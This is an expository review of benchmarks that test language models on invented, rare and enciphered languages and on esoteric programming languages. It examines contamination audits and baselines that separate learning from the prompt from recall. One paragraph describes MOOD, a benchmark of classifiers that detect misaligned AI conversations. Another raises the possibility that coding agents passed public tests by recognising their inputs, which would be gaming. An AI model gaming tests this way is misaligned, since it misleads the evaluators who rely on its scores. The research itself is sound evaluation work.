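For the same stories, the score had a correlation of less than 0.09 with both the Mahalanobis distance and a measure based on how uncertain the model's predictions were. The three evidently do not all measure the same quantity, unfamiliarity. Suresh and colleagues prefer their score because the stories it picked out were the most useful for teaching the model to cope with typing errors. That is a good reason to use it to choose training examples, but it does not show that the score detects whether a text was in the training data.

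Typing errors activated extra features in Llama 3.1 too, even though it learned from the web and must have read millions of such errors. Extra features may therefore be a sign that a text is hard to process, whether or not the model has seen similar text before.

The researchers also tried the score on Shakespeare and modern poetry, but not on an invented language. The strange words in *Lo mip fakus lo dib* would probably affect all the measures, but none of them would show that the sentence has English grammar. To check for this, the tester could give the model the vocabulary and then compare the sentence with a scrambled version, such as *Fakus lo lo dib mip*. If the scrambled version were much more surprising to the model, the model would be relying on the familiar order.

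### Two audits of "out-of-distribution" tests

Some test designers try to prove that their material lies outside the training distribution. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried this in *OODBench* for models that read images as well as text. Their questions ask whether a photograph contains a certain object. They count an object in the photograph as out-of-distribution if it does not belong to the main scene or has an unusual form, like a clock half hidden in the background of a kitchen. They found such objects by using two programs to score how well a picture matches a word, then selecting the poor matches. GPT-4o correctly answered 92% of the ordinary questions and 65% of those about objects that both programs had scored as poor matches.

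For the audit, the researchers found 50 open models whose developers had listed their training data and included COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs, in it. They then checked every caption, dialogue and description of each photograph in that data for mentions of the object in question. A model passed if mentions were rare enough, allowing for sampling error. Of the 50 models, 49 passed with a limit of 5%, but only 27 passed with a limit of 2%.

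The researchers infer from the first result, with 95% confidence, that the objects are out-of-distribution for at least 89% of comparable models. With the stricter limit, the figure falls to 39%, so the conclusion depends heavily on their choice of limit. They also treat the 50 models as independent, although 13 of them are different sizes of InternVL2 and InternVL2.5 and were presumably trained on much the same data.

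Because the test photographs come from a part of COCO that developers normally keep out of training, the researchers applied their selection rules to COCO's training photographs and audited those instead. They used a statistical comparison to argue that the two sets are alike, but it did not cover the test's driving scenes, which come from two other collections. Like a string search, the audit also looks more for specific matches than for familiar structure. A model that has never read a caption about this particular clock may still have seen thousands of other half-hidden clocks.

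The researchers could not examine the training data of closed models such as GPT-4o, so they took the drop in score as evidence that the objects were unfamiliar. That reasoning is circular if the test is also supposed to show that unfamiliar objects lower scores. The scores may have dropped because the objects are hard to see, as they were chosen for the test because the two matching programs had struggled with them.

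Feng and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown training data in their own benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution). They trained their classifiers on a limited set of conversations that excluded seven kinds of bad behaviour, then tested the classifiers on those seven. To check for leaks, they had a language model judge whether samples of the training conversations fitted a description of each behaviour. Between 0% and 7.8% did, compared with 93% to 100% of the test conversations. The researchers attribute most of the matches in the training data to mistakes by the judge.

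This is a better check than a string search because it can find the same behaviour in different words. But it covers only the data that the researchers added. The classifiers began as general language models, and the researchers acknowledge that the test conversations are not out-of-distribution for those models' original training. They argue that a classifier learns what counts as harmful mainly from the later training. Even if that is true of classifiers, the argument does not apply to invented languages, where the worry is that the model has already read about similar grammars and puzzles.

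A tester could adapt the method by giving a judge a description such as "a puzzle in which the reader translates into a verb-first language from a word list". That would find the forum puzzle with *lorima bekti*, which a search for *tasu mipro* would miss. But the judge could read only a sample of a large corpus. If it read 10,000 randomly chosen documents and found no match, the tester could be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 10,000 documents matched. A corpus of a billion documents could still contain about 300,000 such puzzles.

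### An audit of one sentence in Kotava

Kotava is one of the languages in ConlangBench whose words were made up from scratch. Jeong and colleagues give the example *Kot ayik sokoblir nuyaf is miltaf gu bagaliuca is rokeem*, which means "All human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights." Suppose a tester puts the sentence in a prompt with a short Kotava dictionary and asks for an English translation.

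| Respect | What the tester would find | Unfamiliarity |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | Latin letters in pronounceable combinations | Low |
| Vocabulary | No resemblance to natural languages, but texts and dictionaries are online | High in form, though not new |
| Grammar | The words seem to follow the English order | Low in this sentence |
| Task | Translation into English with a word list | Low |
| Content | The opening of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights | Very low |

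Vocabulary needs a two-part rating because words can look strange and still appear in the training data. The researchers collected 4,827 Kotava sentences with English translations, mostly from public sources that a model may also have been trained on. The Kotava word *is* means "and", which would mislead an imitator that relies on English.

The sentence itself provides the evidence for the grammar rating. If "human beings" and "are born" each count as one unit, the English has ten units and the Kotava has ten words. The Kotava word *is* appears twice, in the same positions as "and", and the words in the positions of "free" and "equal" share the ending *-af*. But one sentence cannot establish a language's grammar. This one has no object, so it doesn't show where Kotava puts objects.

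The content is the biggest weakness, because the Universal Declaration is among the most translated documents in the world and websites about languages often use this sentence as a sample. A model that recognised it could write the English without reading the Kotava. Otherwise, it could look up the words in order and get something like "all human born free and equal in dignity and right", which needs only light editing. A correct translation would therefore be almost no evidence that the model had learned any Kotava grammar.

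The easiest fix is to change the content. "All rights are born equal" uses words from the same dictionary, but a model that recites the Declaration will get it wrong. Looking up the words in order would still work, so the tester also has to change the grammar to make this method produce a sensible but incorrect sentence. One new rule is enough for the language at the start of this section. If the object comes first and the subject last, *Lo mip fakus lo dib* means "The cat chases the dog", and a model that swaps each word for its English counterpart will answer "The dog chases the cat".

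## Did the model learn from the prompt or fall back on what it knew?

Suppose the language in which the object comes first and *dib* means "cat" also has a word for "mouse", *ret*. In this language, *Lo ret fakus lo dib* means "The cat chases the mouse". A model that ignored the word-order rule could still give this translation, because English text describes cats chasing mice far more often than mice chasing cats. The correct translation therefore doesn't show that the model learned the rule, even though the language is new.

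In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) call picking up a new pattern from the prompt "task learning" and recalling one from training "task retrieval". They accept that the two can't be completely separated, since a model needs its training to read the prompt. But a tester can measure how much the prompt contributed by changing it and comparing the scores. If the model gives the same answer after the tester deletes a rule about word order from the prompt, it did not need that rule.

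### Questions without the examples

The simplest change is to remove everything in the prompt that the model could learn from. Andrew Bean and colleagues did this in LingOly (2024), a set of UK Linguistics Olympiad puzzles and the forerunner of the test with respelled languages. In their no-context baseline, the model sees a puzzle's questions but not its example sentences, so right answers must come from earlier knowledge or lucky guesses. Khouja and colleagues later adopted this baseline.

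Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions correctly with the examples and 20% without them. The difference of 40 points is the part of its score that depends on the examples. If the model can answer the same 20% from memory in both cases, it worked out half of the questions it did not already know:

(0.60 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.5.

In *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025), OpenAI's o1 got 19 of the LingOly puzzles completely right, mostly in well-known languages with a lot of text. The paper suggests that o1 may have translated from its knowledge of these languages without working out the puzzles. But 15 of the 19 were at the lower levels of difficulty, so o1 may have solved them because they were easy. Running the same puzzles without the examples, as a baseline, would help to decide between the two explanations.

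A model may score low without the examples even if it learned some of the language in training. A few Welsh sentences with translations may help it recognise Welsh and use knowledge that the question alone would not bring out. Some of the 40 points would then come from memory.

### Deleting a single example

Deleting a single example leaves the puzzle recognisable. Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, removed one example at a time from 53 UK olympiad puzzles and counted the questions that involve a word found only in that example. In a puzzle about Pali, for instance, only one example contains *hoti* ("is"), and two questions depend on it. At least one example was essential in this way in 46 of the 53 puzzles. The researchers deleted the example that affected the most questions and told three models to answer "N/A" wherever the remaining information was not enough.

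The models rarely did so, and their scores hardly changed. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 0.73 to 0.66, GPT-5.4 from 0.43 to 0.41 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 0.31 to 0.29. These averages are weak evidence about memory, because one deletion affects only some of a puzzle's questions. The researchers also looked at individual puzzles and found 21 in which Gemini did at least as well after the deletion, even though it had judged the altered version unsolvable. On a Cherokee puzzle, its score rose from 0.70 to 0.90. The researchers argue that losing information should not help a model that works out its answers from the examples.

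That is true of a solver that always gives the same answers, but a model's answers vary between runs, and the researchers ran each version only once. In 14 of the 21 puzzles, the score was the same as before. Gemini may have got the affected question wrong both times and the others right both times.

The count can also overstate the damage because it includes questions in which the lost word appears in the question itself, where the model can still read it. A model that can translate the rest of a Pali sentence might well guess that the remaining word means "is". Producing *hoti* from the English is much harder without knowing Pali, so questions whose answers require a lost word would provide the best evidence of memory. Majmudar and Filatova do not claim to know whether the models relied on memory of the puzzles, knowledge of the languages or good guesses.

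### Kalamang and its grammar book

Kalamang has about 200 speakers, and its first grammar appeared in 2022, according to slides by Aycock, Stap and colleagues about their paper *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024). Garrett Tanzer and colleagues based a test called Machine Translation from One Book on this 500-page grammar. The model has to translate between Kalamang and English using the book and some smaller resources. These are a word list and 375 pairs of translated sentences, according to *Cartridges* (2025), a later study that uses the same test. Tanzer and colleagues claimed that a language model can learn to translate Kalamang from the grammar book in its prompt.

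A grammar book contains explanations and translated examples. To find out which the models used, Aycock and colleagues split the book into two parts, one with the example sentences and word pairs and the other with the explanations. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash either part or the whole book, and scored its translations of 100 sentences by the runs of letters and words they shared with reference translations, much as in ConlangBench.

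| Material in the prompt | Length in tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five examples for each word in the sentence | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The top row is the no-context baseline, where Gemini was given no material on Kalamang. Its scores were low compared with the 18.9 and 18.2 of a simple program that looks up each word in a dictionary, so whatever Gemini knew about Kalamang was of little use to it. These scores are better evidence than the grammar's date, from which the slides infer that models had not seen Kalamang in training, because a model released in 2024 could have been trained on a book from 2022.

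Gemini therefore did learn from the prompt, as Tanzer and colleagues claimed, but mostly from the examples. Adding the explanations to the examples raised the score by 3.6 points in one direction and lowered it by 0.3 in the other. Aycock and colleagues attribute the 3.6 points to vocabulary. Across all their prompts, scores rose with the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt, and the explanations include some of those words. This would also explain why the explanations alone were better than nothing.

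As a further check, the researchers trained NLLB, a much smaller translation program, on the book's example sentences but not its explanations. It scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book. It scored 28.6 when translating from Kalamang, lower than Gemini's score.

They also tested Nepali, which Gemini already knew. It scored 65.2 when translating into English with no material in the prompt and 64.4 with a Nepali grammar. A tester who had run only the test with the grammar would have seen a score nearly twice as high as for Kalamang and might have credited it to the grammar.

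However, translation scores are a poor measure of whether a model has learned grammar, because a translation with the right words in the wrong order shares many letters with the correct one. *Do Large Language Models Grasp the Grammar?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak correlation between how well models translated Luxembourgish and how well they understood its grammar. Aycock and colleagues therefore also gave Gemini two tasks that depend more on grammar: telling Kalamang sentences from scrambled versions, and labelling the parts of each word with their meanings or grammatical functions. The full explanations still did not help. A summary of the language's main features, such as its word order, helped slightly when combined with the examples, raising accuracy by up to three points in the first task and by less than one in the second.

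### French in disguise

Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025) point out in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation* that a grammar book may become confusing once its examples are removed. To avoid this problem, and to be sure that the model could not already know the language, they wrote short grammars of French and Latin, enciphered every French or Latin word in them, and told the model that the result was a newly invented language.

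The cipher had to hide the words without destroying the grammar. Modern ciphers scramble a text so thoroughly that two forms of the same word no longer look alike. Simple ciphers keep the forms alike, but language models can often decode them. The researchers compromised by replacing some letters with single letters and others with pairs of letters. For some of the French material, they also reversed the order of the letters in each sentence and rewrote the grammar to match, so that suffixes became prefixes. Each of the 1,400 test items had its own randomly chosen cipher, so each was in effect written in a separate language.

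One item requires the phrase "the large horses". The French word *cheval* ("horse") has the irregular plural *chevaux*. The cipher turns *cheval* into *jeugzorc*, the only form of the word in the prompt's dictionary. Most nouns form their plural by adding *-çà*, the disguised *-s*, which would give *jeugzorcçà*. But under the grammar's rules, nouns with the disguised ending *-al* usually change it to the disguised *-aux*, so the right form is *jeugzorvàt*. A model that relies only on the general tendency of languages to have plural endings will get this wrong.

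The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini three versions of each prompt. The first had only the necessary dictionary entries. The second added translated examples from the grammar, and the third added the relevant passages of the grammar, which contain the same examples with explanations. Any difference between the second and third is due to the explanations. The table shows how often the model's translation from English was exactly right when it wrote out its reasoning. The last column is for a copy of the model the researchers trained on similar exercises in disguised French.

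| Grammar required | Dictionary | With examples | With examples and explanations | The same, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural nouns | 0% | 15% | 66% | 98% |
| Plural nouns with masculine adjectives | 0% | 2.5% | 31% | 95% |
| Plural nouns with feminine adjectives | 0% | 0% | 3% | 91% |
| Verb forms | 0% | 6% | 20% | 76% |
| Verb forms and plural nouns | 0% | 0% | 8% | 91% |
| Plural nouns and agreeing past participles | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
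| Latin verbs, subjects and objects | 0% | 1% | 3% | 3% |

The zeros in the first column are unsurprising, since the dictionary does not give the endings. The rise from 15% to 66% is the strongest evidence that a model can learn from an explanation. Most of the nouns in the dictionary do not appear in the grammar, so the model often had to apply a rule to a word without seeing an example of that word.

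The effect shrinks quickly as the grammar becomes more complex. The dictionary lists only the masculine form of adjectives, so feminine adjectives require one more step, which reduced the score from 31% to 3%. Exact scoring exaggerates the fall somewhat, because a model that gets each of four endings right 60% of the time gets the whole phrase right only 13% of the time.

The trained copy did far better on disguised French but no better on disguised Latin. It may have learned how French grammar works, and so needed the explanations mainly to find out what the endings looked like in each cipher. If so, it was both learning from the prompt and falling back on training. Marmonier and colleagues take the failure on Latin as a sign that training on one type of language does not produce a general ability to learn from grammar books.

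Translation into English was easier for the untrained model. It got 32% right on average with the explanations and 23% with the examples alone, compared with 9.5% and 1.8% in the other direction. A model translating into English can use its knowledge of English to fill gaps, but it has to get the endings of an invented language from the prompt, so translation into the unfamiliar language is the stricter test of learning. Sánchez and colleagues saw a similar contrast in the small models that entered their olympiad competition. The ten best entries solved Komnzo-to-English translation more often than any other task, but none got an exact answer translating English into Komnzo.

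These results are compatible with those for Kalamang. Marmonier and colleagues gave the model only the passages and dictionary entries it needed, and chose items that a model could get right only by applying the rules. Aycock and colleagues gave it a whole book written for linguists and scored ordinary translations, in which knowing the words matters most. A model that can follow a rule about plurals when given the rule directly may still fail to find and use it among 80,000 tokens of explanation. Marmonier and colleagues tested only one model, a small one, but that is enough to show that some models can learn from explanations.

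### Manchu with its letters moved

Enciphering a language can also show how much of it a model already knew. In *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages*, Pei, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with Manchu, a critically endangered language. They replaced each vowel with the next vowel in the alphabet and each consonant with the next consonant, so that *amban* became *encep*. They enciphered all the Manchu in the sentences, dictionary entries and examples, and left the English unchanged. The prompt contained the same information, but knowing Manchu should no longer help.

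The phrase *mini morisa be ganabufi*, which says that the speaker had some horses fetched, illustrates the difference. One version of the prompt listed *morin* ("horse") but did not explain that *-sa* is a plural ending, yet the model wrote "horses". In the enciphered version, *morisa* became *nusote*, and the model wrote "horse". With the unenciphered text, the model had evidently recognised the Manchu plural ending, or at least made a lucky guess.

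All the models did slightly worse on enciphered Manchu across the 337 test sentences, and DeepSeek-V3's score fell most noticeably. The researchers suspect that its training data contained more Manchu, because it included large collections of Chinese text. The other models' scores fell only a little, and the researchers conclude that the models relied mainly on the prompt.

This conclusion depends on the cipher, a simple kind that models can often decode. A model that turned *nusote* back into *morisa* could still use its knowledge of Manchu, which would make the fall too small. The new spellings may also be harder to process for reasons unrelated to prior knowledge, which would make the fall too large. Using a different random substitution for each sentence would address the first problem but not the second.

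The researchers also measured what each kind of material contributed in ordinary Manchu. On BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, GPT-4o scored 3.1 when given only the sentence with its words split into their parts, and 7.6 with dictionary entries added. Adding similar example sentences raised the score to 8.8, and adding passages from a grammar raised it to 8.9. As with Kalamang, the model learned much more from words and examples than from grammatical explanations.

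### Reversible and irreversible substitutions

Fang and colleagues compared two ciphers that replace the same part of the vocabulary with other English words. One replaces each word consistently, so a model can learn it, while the other picks replacements at random, so a model can't. In one of their tasks, the prompt contains product reviews labelled as positive or negative, and the model has to label another review.

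Take the review "Good camera, good screen, bad battery", and suppose that the substitution involves four words: *good*, *bad*, *lamp* and *spoon*.

| Substitution | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | *good* → *lamp*, *lamp* → *bad*, *bad* → *spoon*, *spoon* → *good* | "Lamp camera, lamp screen, spoon battery" |
| Irreversible | Each time one of the four words occurs, replace it with any of the four at random | "Spoon camera, bad screen, lamp battery" |

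Anyone who works out the first rule can restore the original review, because *lamp* always stands for *good* and *spoon* for *bad*. That is impossible with the second version, because one *good* has become *spoon* and the other has become *bad*, and *lamp* may stand for something else in the next review.

The model can learn the reversible substitution from the labelled reviews in the prompt, because *lamp* appears mostly in positive reviews and *spoon* mostly in negative ones. With the irreversible substitution, each of the four words is equally likely to appear in either kind of review.

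Both prompts have the same instructions, labels and unchanged words, such as "camera" and "battery". If a model can guess some labels from these, it should do so equally well in both cases. Suppose these guesses add *r* points to its score, and using the consistent substitution adds another *l*. The model then scores *r* + *l* with the reversible substitution and *r* with the irreversible one. Because the researchers drew the substitution at random, the model cannot have learned it in training, so the gap between the scores, *l*, measures learning from the prompt.

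With 20 labelled Amazon reviews in the prompt and 60% of the vocabulary replaced, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) labelled 72.3% of new reviews correctly with the reversible substitution and 64.7% with the irreversible one. The gap of 7.6 points is modest, but it grew from 4.7 points with five reviews in the prompt to 10.1 with 50, as one would expect if the model learned from them. Across four models and four tasks, the reversible substitution gave a higher score in 13 of the 16 combinations. The gap was no larger for a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters.

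A model could produce this gap without deciphering the reviews, by noticing that *lamp* tends to come with the label "positive" and never connecting it with *good*. That would still be learning from the prompt, but of a simple kind that depends on which words occur together. Links between words and labels are less useful in the other two tasks, which were choosing the right continuation of a text and working out what a pronoun refers to. The gaps in these tasks were mostly small, although Qwen 2.5 had one of 9.5 points when choosing continuations. The researchers also replaced fewer words in these tasks, which would reduce the gap in any case.

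Fang and colleagues also examined Llama's internal representations. As a replaced word recurred in the prompt, the model came to rank the replacement above the original in places where the original would have appeared, though the researchers describe this trend as weak. It could be a sign of deciphering, or it could reflect a tendency to predict words that have already appeared in the prompt.

A tester can use the same control with an invented language. In one prompt, *mip* means "dog" in every example, while in the other, "dog" is translated with a randomly chosen invented word each time it appears. If a model translates a new sentence equally well after both prompts, it did not learn the vocabulary from the examples.

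### Rare languages and invented ones

A rare real language is a better test than an invented one of whether a model could help people who use such languages. Real languages have complications that few testers would think to invent. In Manchu, *tere* can mean "that" or "sitting", and *gvsai ejen*, literally "ruler of the banner", is the title of a lieutenant-general. A model that does well with a tidy invented grammar may fail on these. Using a real language also keeps the tester from accidentally making the grammar too easy or too much like English.

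Real languages are less suitable when the tester needs to be sure that the model has no prior knowledge of the language. Marmonier and colleagues point out that even a language with no text online may share words or endings with a widely used relative or neighbour, and that supposedly English training data can contain text in other languages. Sánchez and colleagues found small amounts of text labelled as Yup'ik and Yélî Dnye, two of the languages in their olympiad problems, in public web collections. When large models had to pick out real words of the olympiad languages from four options in their quiz, they were right 38% to 75% of the time. This knowledge did not predict success on the problems in any simple way, since the models they submitted to the jury did well on the Yup'ik problem and badly on the Yélî Dnye one.

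A rare language can also stop being unfamiliar once people use it as a test. *SIEVE* (2026), which uses the Kalamang test for a new training method, prints no example questions from it to avoid leaking them. But the grammar book is already public, and papers about the test have spread its contents further. A tester using Kalamang with a new model should first run the test with no material in the prompt. If the model scores well above the 11.0 and 12.7 that Gemini 1.5 Flash scored, Kalamang is no longer new to it.

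An invented language is better than a real one for isolating what a model learns from a particular rule. The tester can add or remove the rule without changing anything else, and can replace the whole vocabulary whenever the old one may have leaked. But the results may not carry over to real languages, and the grammar may be familiar even if the words are not, as when the language is French with its words replaced.

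Enciphering a rare language by random substitution keeps the grammar of a real language but makes it much harder for the model to use any words it has memorised. Nobody seems to have tried this with Kalamang. Testing a current model with the original book and then an enciphered version would help show how much of its score comes from having read about Kalamang before.

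## Does failure show a missing ability or an unfair test?

In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed nearly all of 80 short problems when it had to solve them in unusual programming languages. In a second test that June, it solved all but one of the same problems in four of those languages. The model had the same name and reasoning setting both times, but the June software let it run code.

A model may fail on unfamiliar material because it lacks the ability the test is meant to measure. It may also fail because the material is hard for anyone, the answer is very long, the tokenizer splits the text awkwardly, or the model has no way to check its work. The two tests of GPT-5.4 help separate these causes.

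### The same problems in five odd languages

People design esoteric programming languages as jokes, puzzles or experiments. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses five of them. Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Shakespeare programs read like a play script, in which "a big big cat" stands for the number 4. Befunge-98 programs are grids of characters that the computer can follow in four directions. Unlambda has no variables, only functions that act on other functions. Brainfuck has eight commands, each a single punctuation mark.

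The problems range from adding two integers to finding the longest increasing sequence in a list. Each prompt included documentation for the language, and a program counted as a solution only if its output was exactly right in six tests. The paper lists Python and JavaScript scores for four models, which solved between 98.8% and 100% of the problems. In the esoteric languages, no model scored above 11.2%, and none solved a problem above the easiest of the four difficulty levels. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by an average of only 0.8 points.

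Sharma, Thorat and Chopra then gave the problems to agents in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026). Agents are models running in software that lets them edit files, run commands and keep their work from one problem to the next. They could run their programs as often as they liked but had three submissions per problem. The researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter, the program that runs its code, was too slow.

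Over the four remaining languages, GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7%, Claude Opus 4.6 86.9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 66.3%, GPT-5.4 mini 32.5%, Claude Haiku 4.5 24.7% and Kimi K2.5 11.3%. (The researchers' settings list the last one as "kimi-k2-thinking", so it is unclear exactly which Kimi model they tested.)

| Language | Projects on GitHub | GPT-5.4 in March, best method | GPT-5.4 in June | Haiku 4.5 in June |
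|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% | 5.0% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% | 81.3% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% | 5.0% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% | – | – |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% | 7.5% |

The June study describes its tests as hidden, but they came from a dataset Sharma and Chopra had already made public. An agent that found them online could have passed by recognising the six inputs for each problem. The code the researchers publish from successful sessions does real arithmetic, which is evidence against the agents having passed this way.

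### Programs that write programs

A Brainfuck program works on a long row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255. The commands `>` and `<` move one cell to the right or left, and `+` and `-` change the number in the current cell by one. Cells have no names. Suppose a programmer keeps a total in cell 5 and a carried digit in cell 2. Starting from cell 0, adding 3 to the total and 1 to the carried digit takes `>>>>>+++<<<+`. If the programmer later moves the total to cell 6, every run of arrows leading to or from it becomes wrong.

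The strongest agents avoided this by writing a generator, an ordinary program that outputs Brainfuck code. The generator keeps a list of named cells and tracks the current position. The agent can then write the equivalent of "add 3 to *total*, add 1 to *carry*" in Python, and the generator produces the arrows. If the total moves to another cell, the agent changes one number and reruns the generator. The researchers call this strategy metaprogramming, and their main prompts did not suggest it.

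Opus wrote its first few Brainfuck programs by hand. On the fourth problem, adding two integers, its 1,884-character program failed. It then wrote a Python generator, which produced a 24,500-character Brainfuck program that passed all six tests. Such programs are long partly because a cell cannot hold a number above 255 and one test has the answer 1000, so Opus's generator stored each decimal digit in its own cell. Opus reused the generator's parts for later problems.

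The length of these programs is itself an obstacle. Suppose a model writing by hand gets each character right 99.99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the program. It would finish a 1,884-character program without a mistake 83% of the time, but a 24,500-character program only 9% of the time. A generator can repeat a correct fragment as often as necessary without introducing mistakes.

The agents did not depend on Python in particular. Opus solved 64 of the 80 Brainfuck problems with generators in Python, 63 in JavaScript and 55 in Rust, and GPT-5.4 solved 79, 77 and 79.

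### Brainfuck by hand

When Sharma and colleagues forbade generators, Opus solved 27 of the 80 Brainfuck problems and GPT-5.4 solved 29. Both also did much worse on Befunge-98. The researchers conclude that generators were a cause of the high scores and not just a habit of strong agents.

To enforce the ban, the researchers also took away the agents' access to the command line, which an agent could have used for other purposes, such as running many tests at once with a script. The missing tools may therefore account for some of the 50 problems that GPT-5.4 lost.

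GPT-5.4 solved 29 problems by writing Brainfuck by hand, whereas in March it solved at most five, even with up to five rounds of error messages. Much of the March failure therefore cannot have come from an inability to write Brainfuck directly. The agent had more attempts than the model had in March and could look back at earlier solutions, although the two studies also gave different instructions.

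The researchers then tried to help three weaker agents. One version of the prompt gave them advice, based on Opus's sessions, to write a generator, build reusable parts, test them, and correct the generator instead of its output. Another version added helper code but no solved problems. The table shows how many of the 80 problems each agent solved.

| Agent | Brainfuck: no help | Advice | Advice and code | Befunge-98: no help | Advice | Advice and code |
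|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The Brainfuck code included parts for assigning cells, adding decimal numbers and printing them. With these parts, Sonnet solved as many problems as Opus. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could evidently use a generator but not build one, even when told about the strategy.

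This explanation does not fit Befunge-98 as well. The helper code for that language was only a simulator for running programs, and the agents could already run programs with the test software. It contained no parts for a generator, so it is unclear why GPT-5.4 mini's score rose from 15 to 64.

### Adaptation, or a route back to Python?

Writing a generator may count as successful adaptation to an unfamiliar language, since a generator works only if the agent knows what the target language's commands do. To copy a number in Brainfuck, for example, a program has to empty one cell while filling two others, then use one of the two to restore the original. The agent has to get many such fragments right and make them work together. Human programmers also rarely write machine code by hand, because compilers produce it from more convenient languages. A test that forbids generators may measure how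 reliably a model can count the arrow symbols in its code.

The same behaviour also looks like a way of avoiding the unfamiliar language. The agent works out the algorithm in Python, where models already solve nearly all of these problems, and needs Brainfuck only for a limited set of fragments. The instructions supplied some of these, including the one for copying a number. Since GitHub has about 2,000 Brainfuck projects, the training data may also contain generators of this kind. On this reading, the agent is like a model that translates a question about fear into English, answers it in English and translates the answer back. Sonnet's rise from 12 to 64 supports this reading, because Sonnet could do most of the rest once it had the Brainfuck fragments.

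The reading that matters depends on what the tester wants to know. A company with its own in-house programming language mainly needs programs that work, so the 99.7% is the relevant figure. That figure is also strong evidence against surface imitation, because word associations are unlikely to produce a correct program of 24,500 characters. But it does not show that GPT-5.4's programming skill is independent of familiar languages. The 29 problems solved by hand are better evidence of that, but not conclusive, because a model can plan in Python while it reasons and then translate the plan by hand.

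### Rare or merely hard?

Sharma and Chopra attribute the low scores in March mainly to a shortage of training text. They divide the languages into two groups by scarcity. Models mostly wrote valid programs that gave wrong answers in the less scarce group, Brainfuck and Befunge-98, while most programs in the scarcer group were invalid. But by their own count, Befunge-98 has fewer projects on GitHub than Whitespace, which they put in the scarcer group.

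The June results fit the scarcity explanation even less well. Brainfuck has 16 times as many projects as Whitespace, yet Haiku solved 81% of the problems in Whitespace and 5% in Brainfuck. Whitespace has ordinary commands for adding two numbers, reading a number and printing one, while a Brainfuck programmer has to build these from single steps. A language's difficulty predicts Haiku's scores better than its rarity does.

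Sharma and Chopra reply to this objection by pointing to much harder tasks that AI systems have done well, such as olympiad mathematics. Those results show that models can solve some hard problems, but not how hard it is to write Brainfuck. Sharma and Chopra report no human scores for comparison. One of them solved most of the problems using the documentation that the models received, which shows that the tasks were possible. But that author could run and correct each program until it worked, whereas the models had at most five rounds of corrections.

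The score of 0% in Whitespace probably reflects the test more than the models' ability. Sharma and Chopra checked that tokenizers can reproduce a correct Whitespace program exactly, so the characters were available to the models. They found that models tended to add visible text, such as an introduction in English, and that the interpreter then rejected the whole program. Yet they also describe Whitespace as a language that ignores visible characters. The models may therefore have failed partly because of a rule that is not part of the language, although some programs would have failed anyway because the spaces between English words would still count as commands.

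The worked examples raise a similar doubt. The paper lists three for each language, and all are among the 80 test problems. If a model saw a finished Whitespace program for printing "Hello World" and then had to write one, it only needed to copy that program. All five models still scored 0%. Either the researchers left out the example when testing that problem, or the models could not return even a copied program in an acceptable form.

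The test in the Shakespeare programming language may also have been flawed. A sample solution in the March paper contains the line "You are 72", which the June instructions list as invalid. If both studies used the same interpreter, either the sample solution or the instructions are incorrect.

Feedback helps only some models. In March, error messages raised GPT-5.4's score on Befunge-98 from 2.5% to 11.2%. In June, the researchers varied how many times an agent could run its programs on each problem, from three to unlimited. With more runs, Opus improved on both Brainfuck and Befunge-98, while Sonnet improved only on Befunge-98. Haiku solved almost no problems even with unlimited runs, so a lack of feedback cannot explain its failure.

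### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

An older dispute over letter-string analogies shows how hard it can be to tell which ability is responsible for a failure. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed these puzzles for studying how people see similarities. If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what does *i j k l* change to? Most people answer *i j k m*, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 beat the average student on most types of these puzzles.

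Critics suspected that GPT-3 was relying on its familiarity with the alphabet. Damian Hodel and Jevin West reported in *Response* (2023) that GPT-3 scored below 10% on several types of puzzle when they shuffled the alphabet and used larger steps between letters. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) moved between two and 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and showed each solver the new order. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75% over all the alphabets and GPT-4 averaged 45%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models' scores fell sharply when the alphabet changed. People and models both did badly on the hardest puzzles, whichever alphabet they had.

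Lewis and Mitchell also ran a comprehension check, which they adopted from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They asked the models which letter comes after or before a given letter in a made-up alphabet. GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time and the previous letter at least 97% of the time. Since it had understood the new alphabets, they concluded that its ability to draw analogies was fragile.

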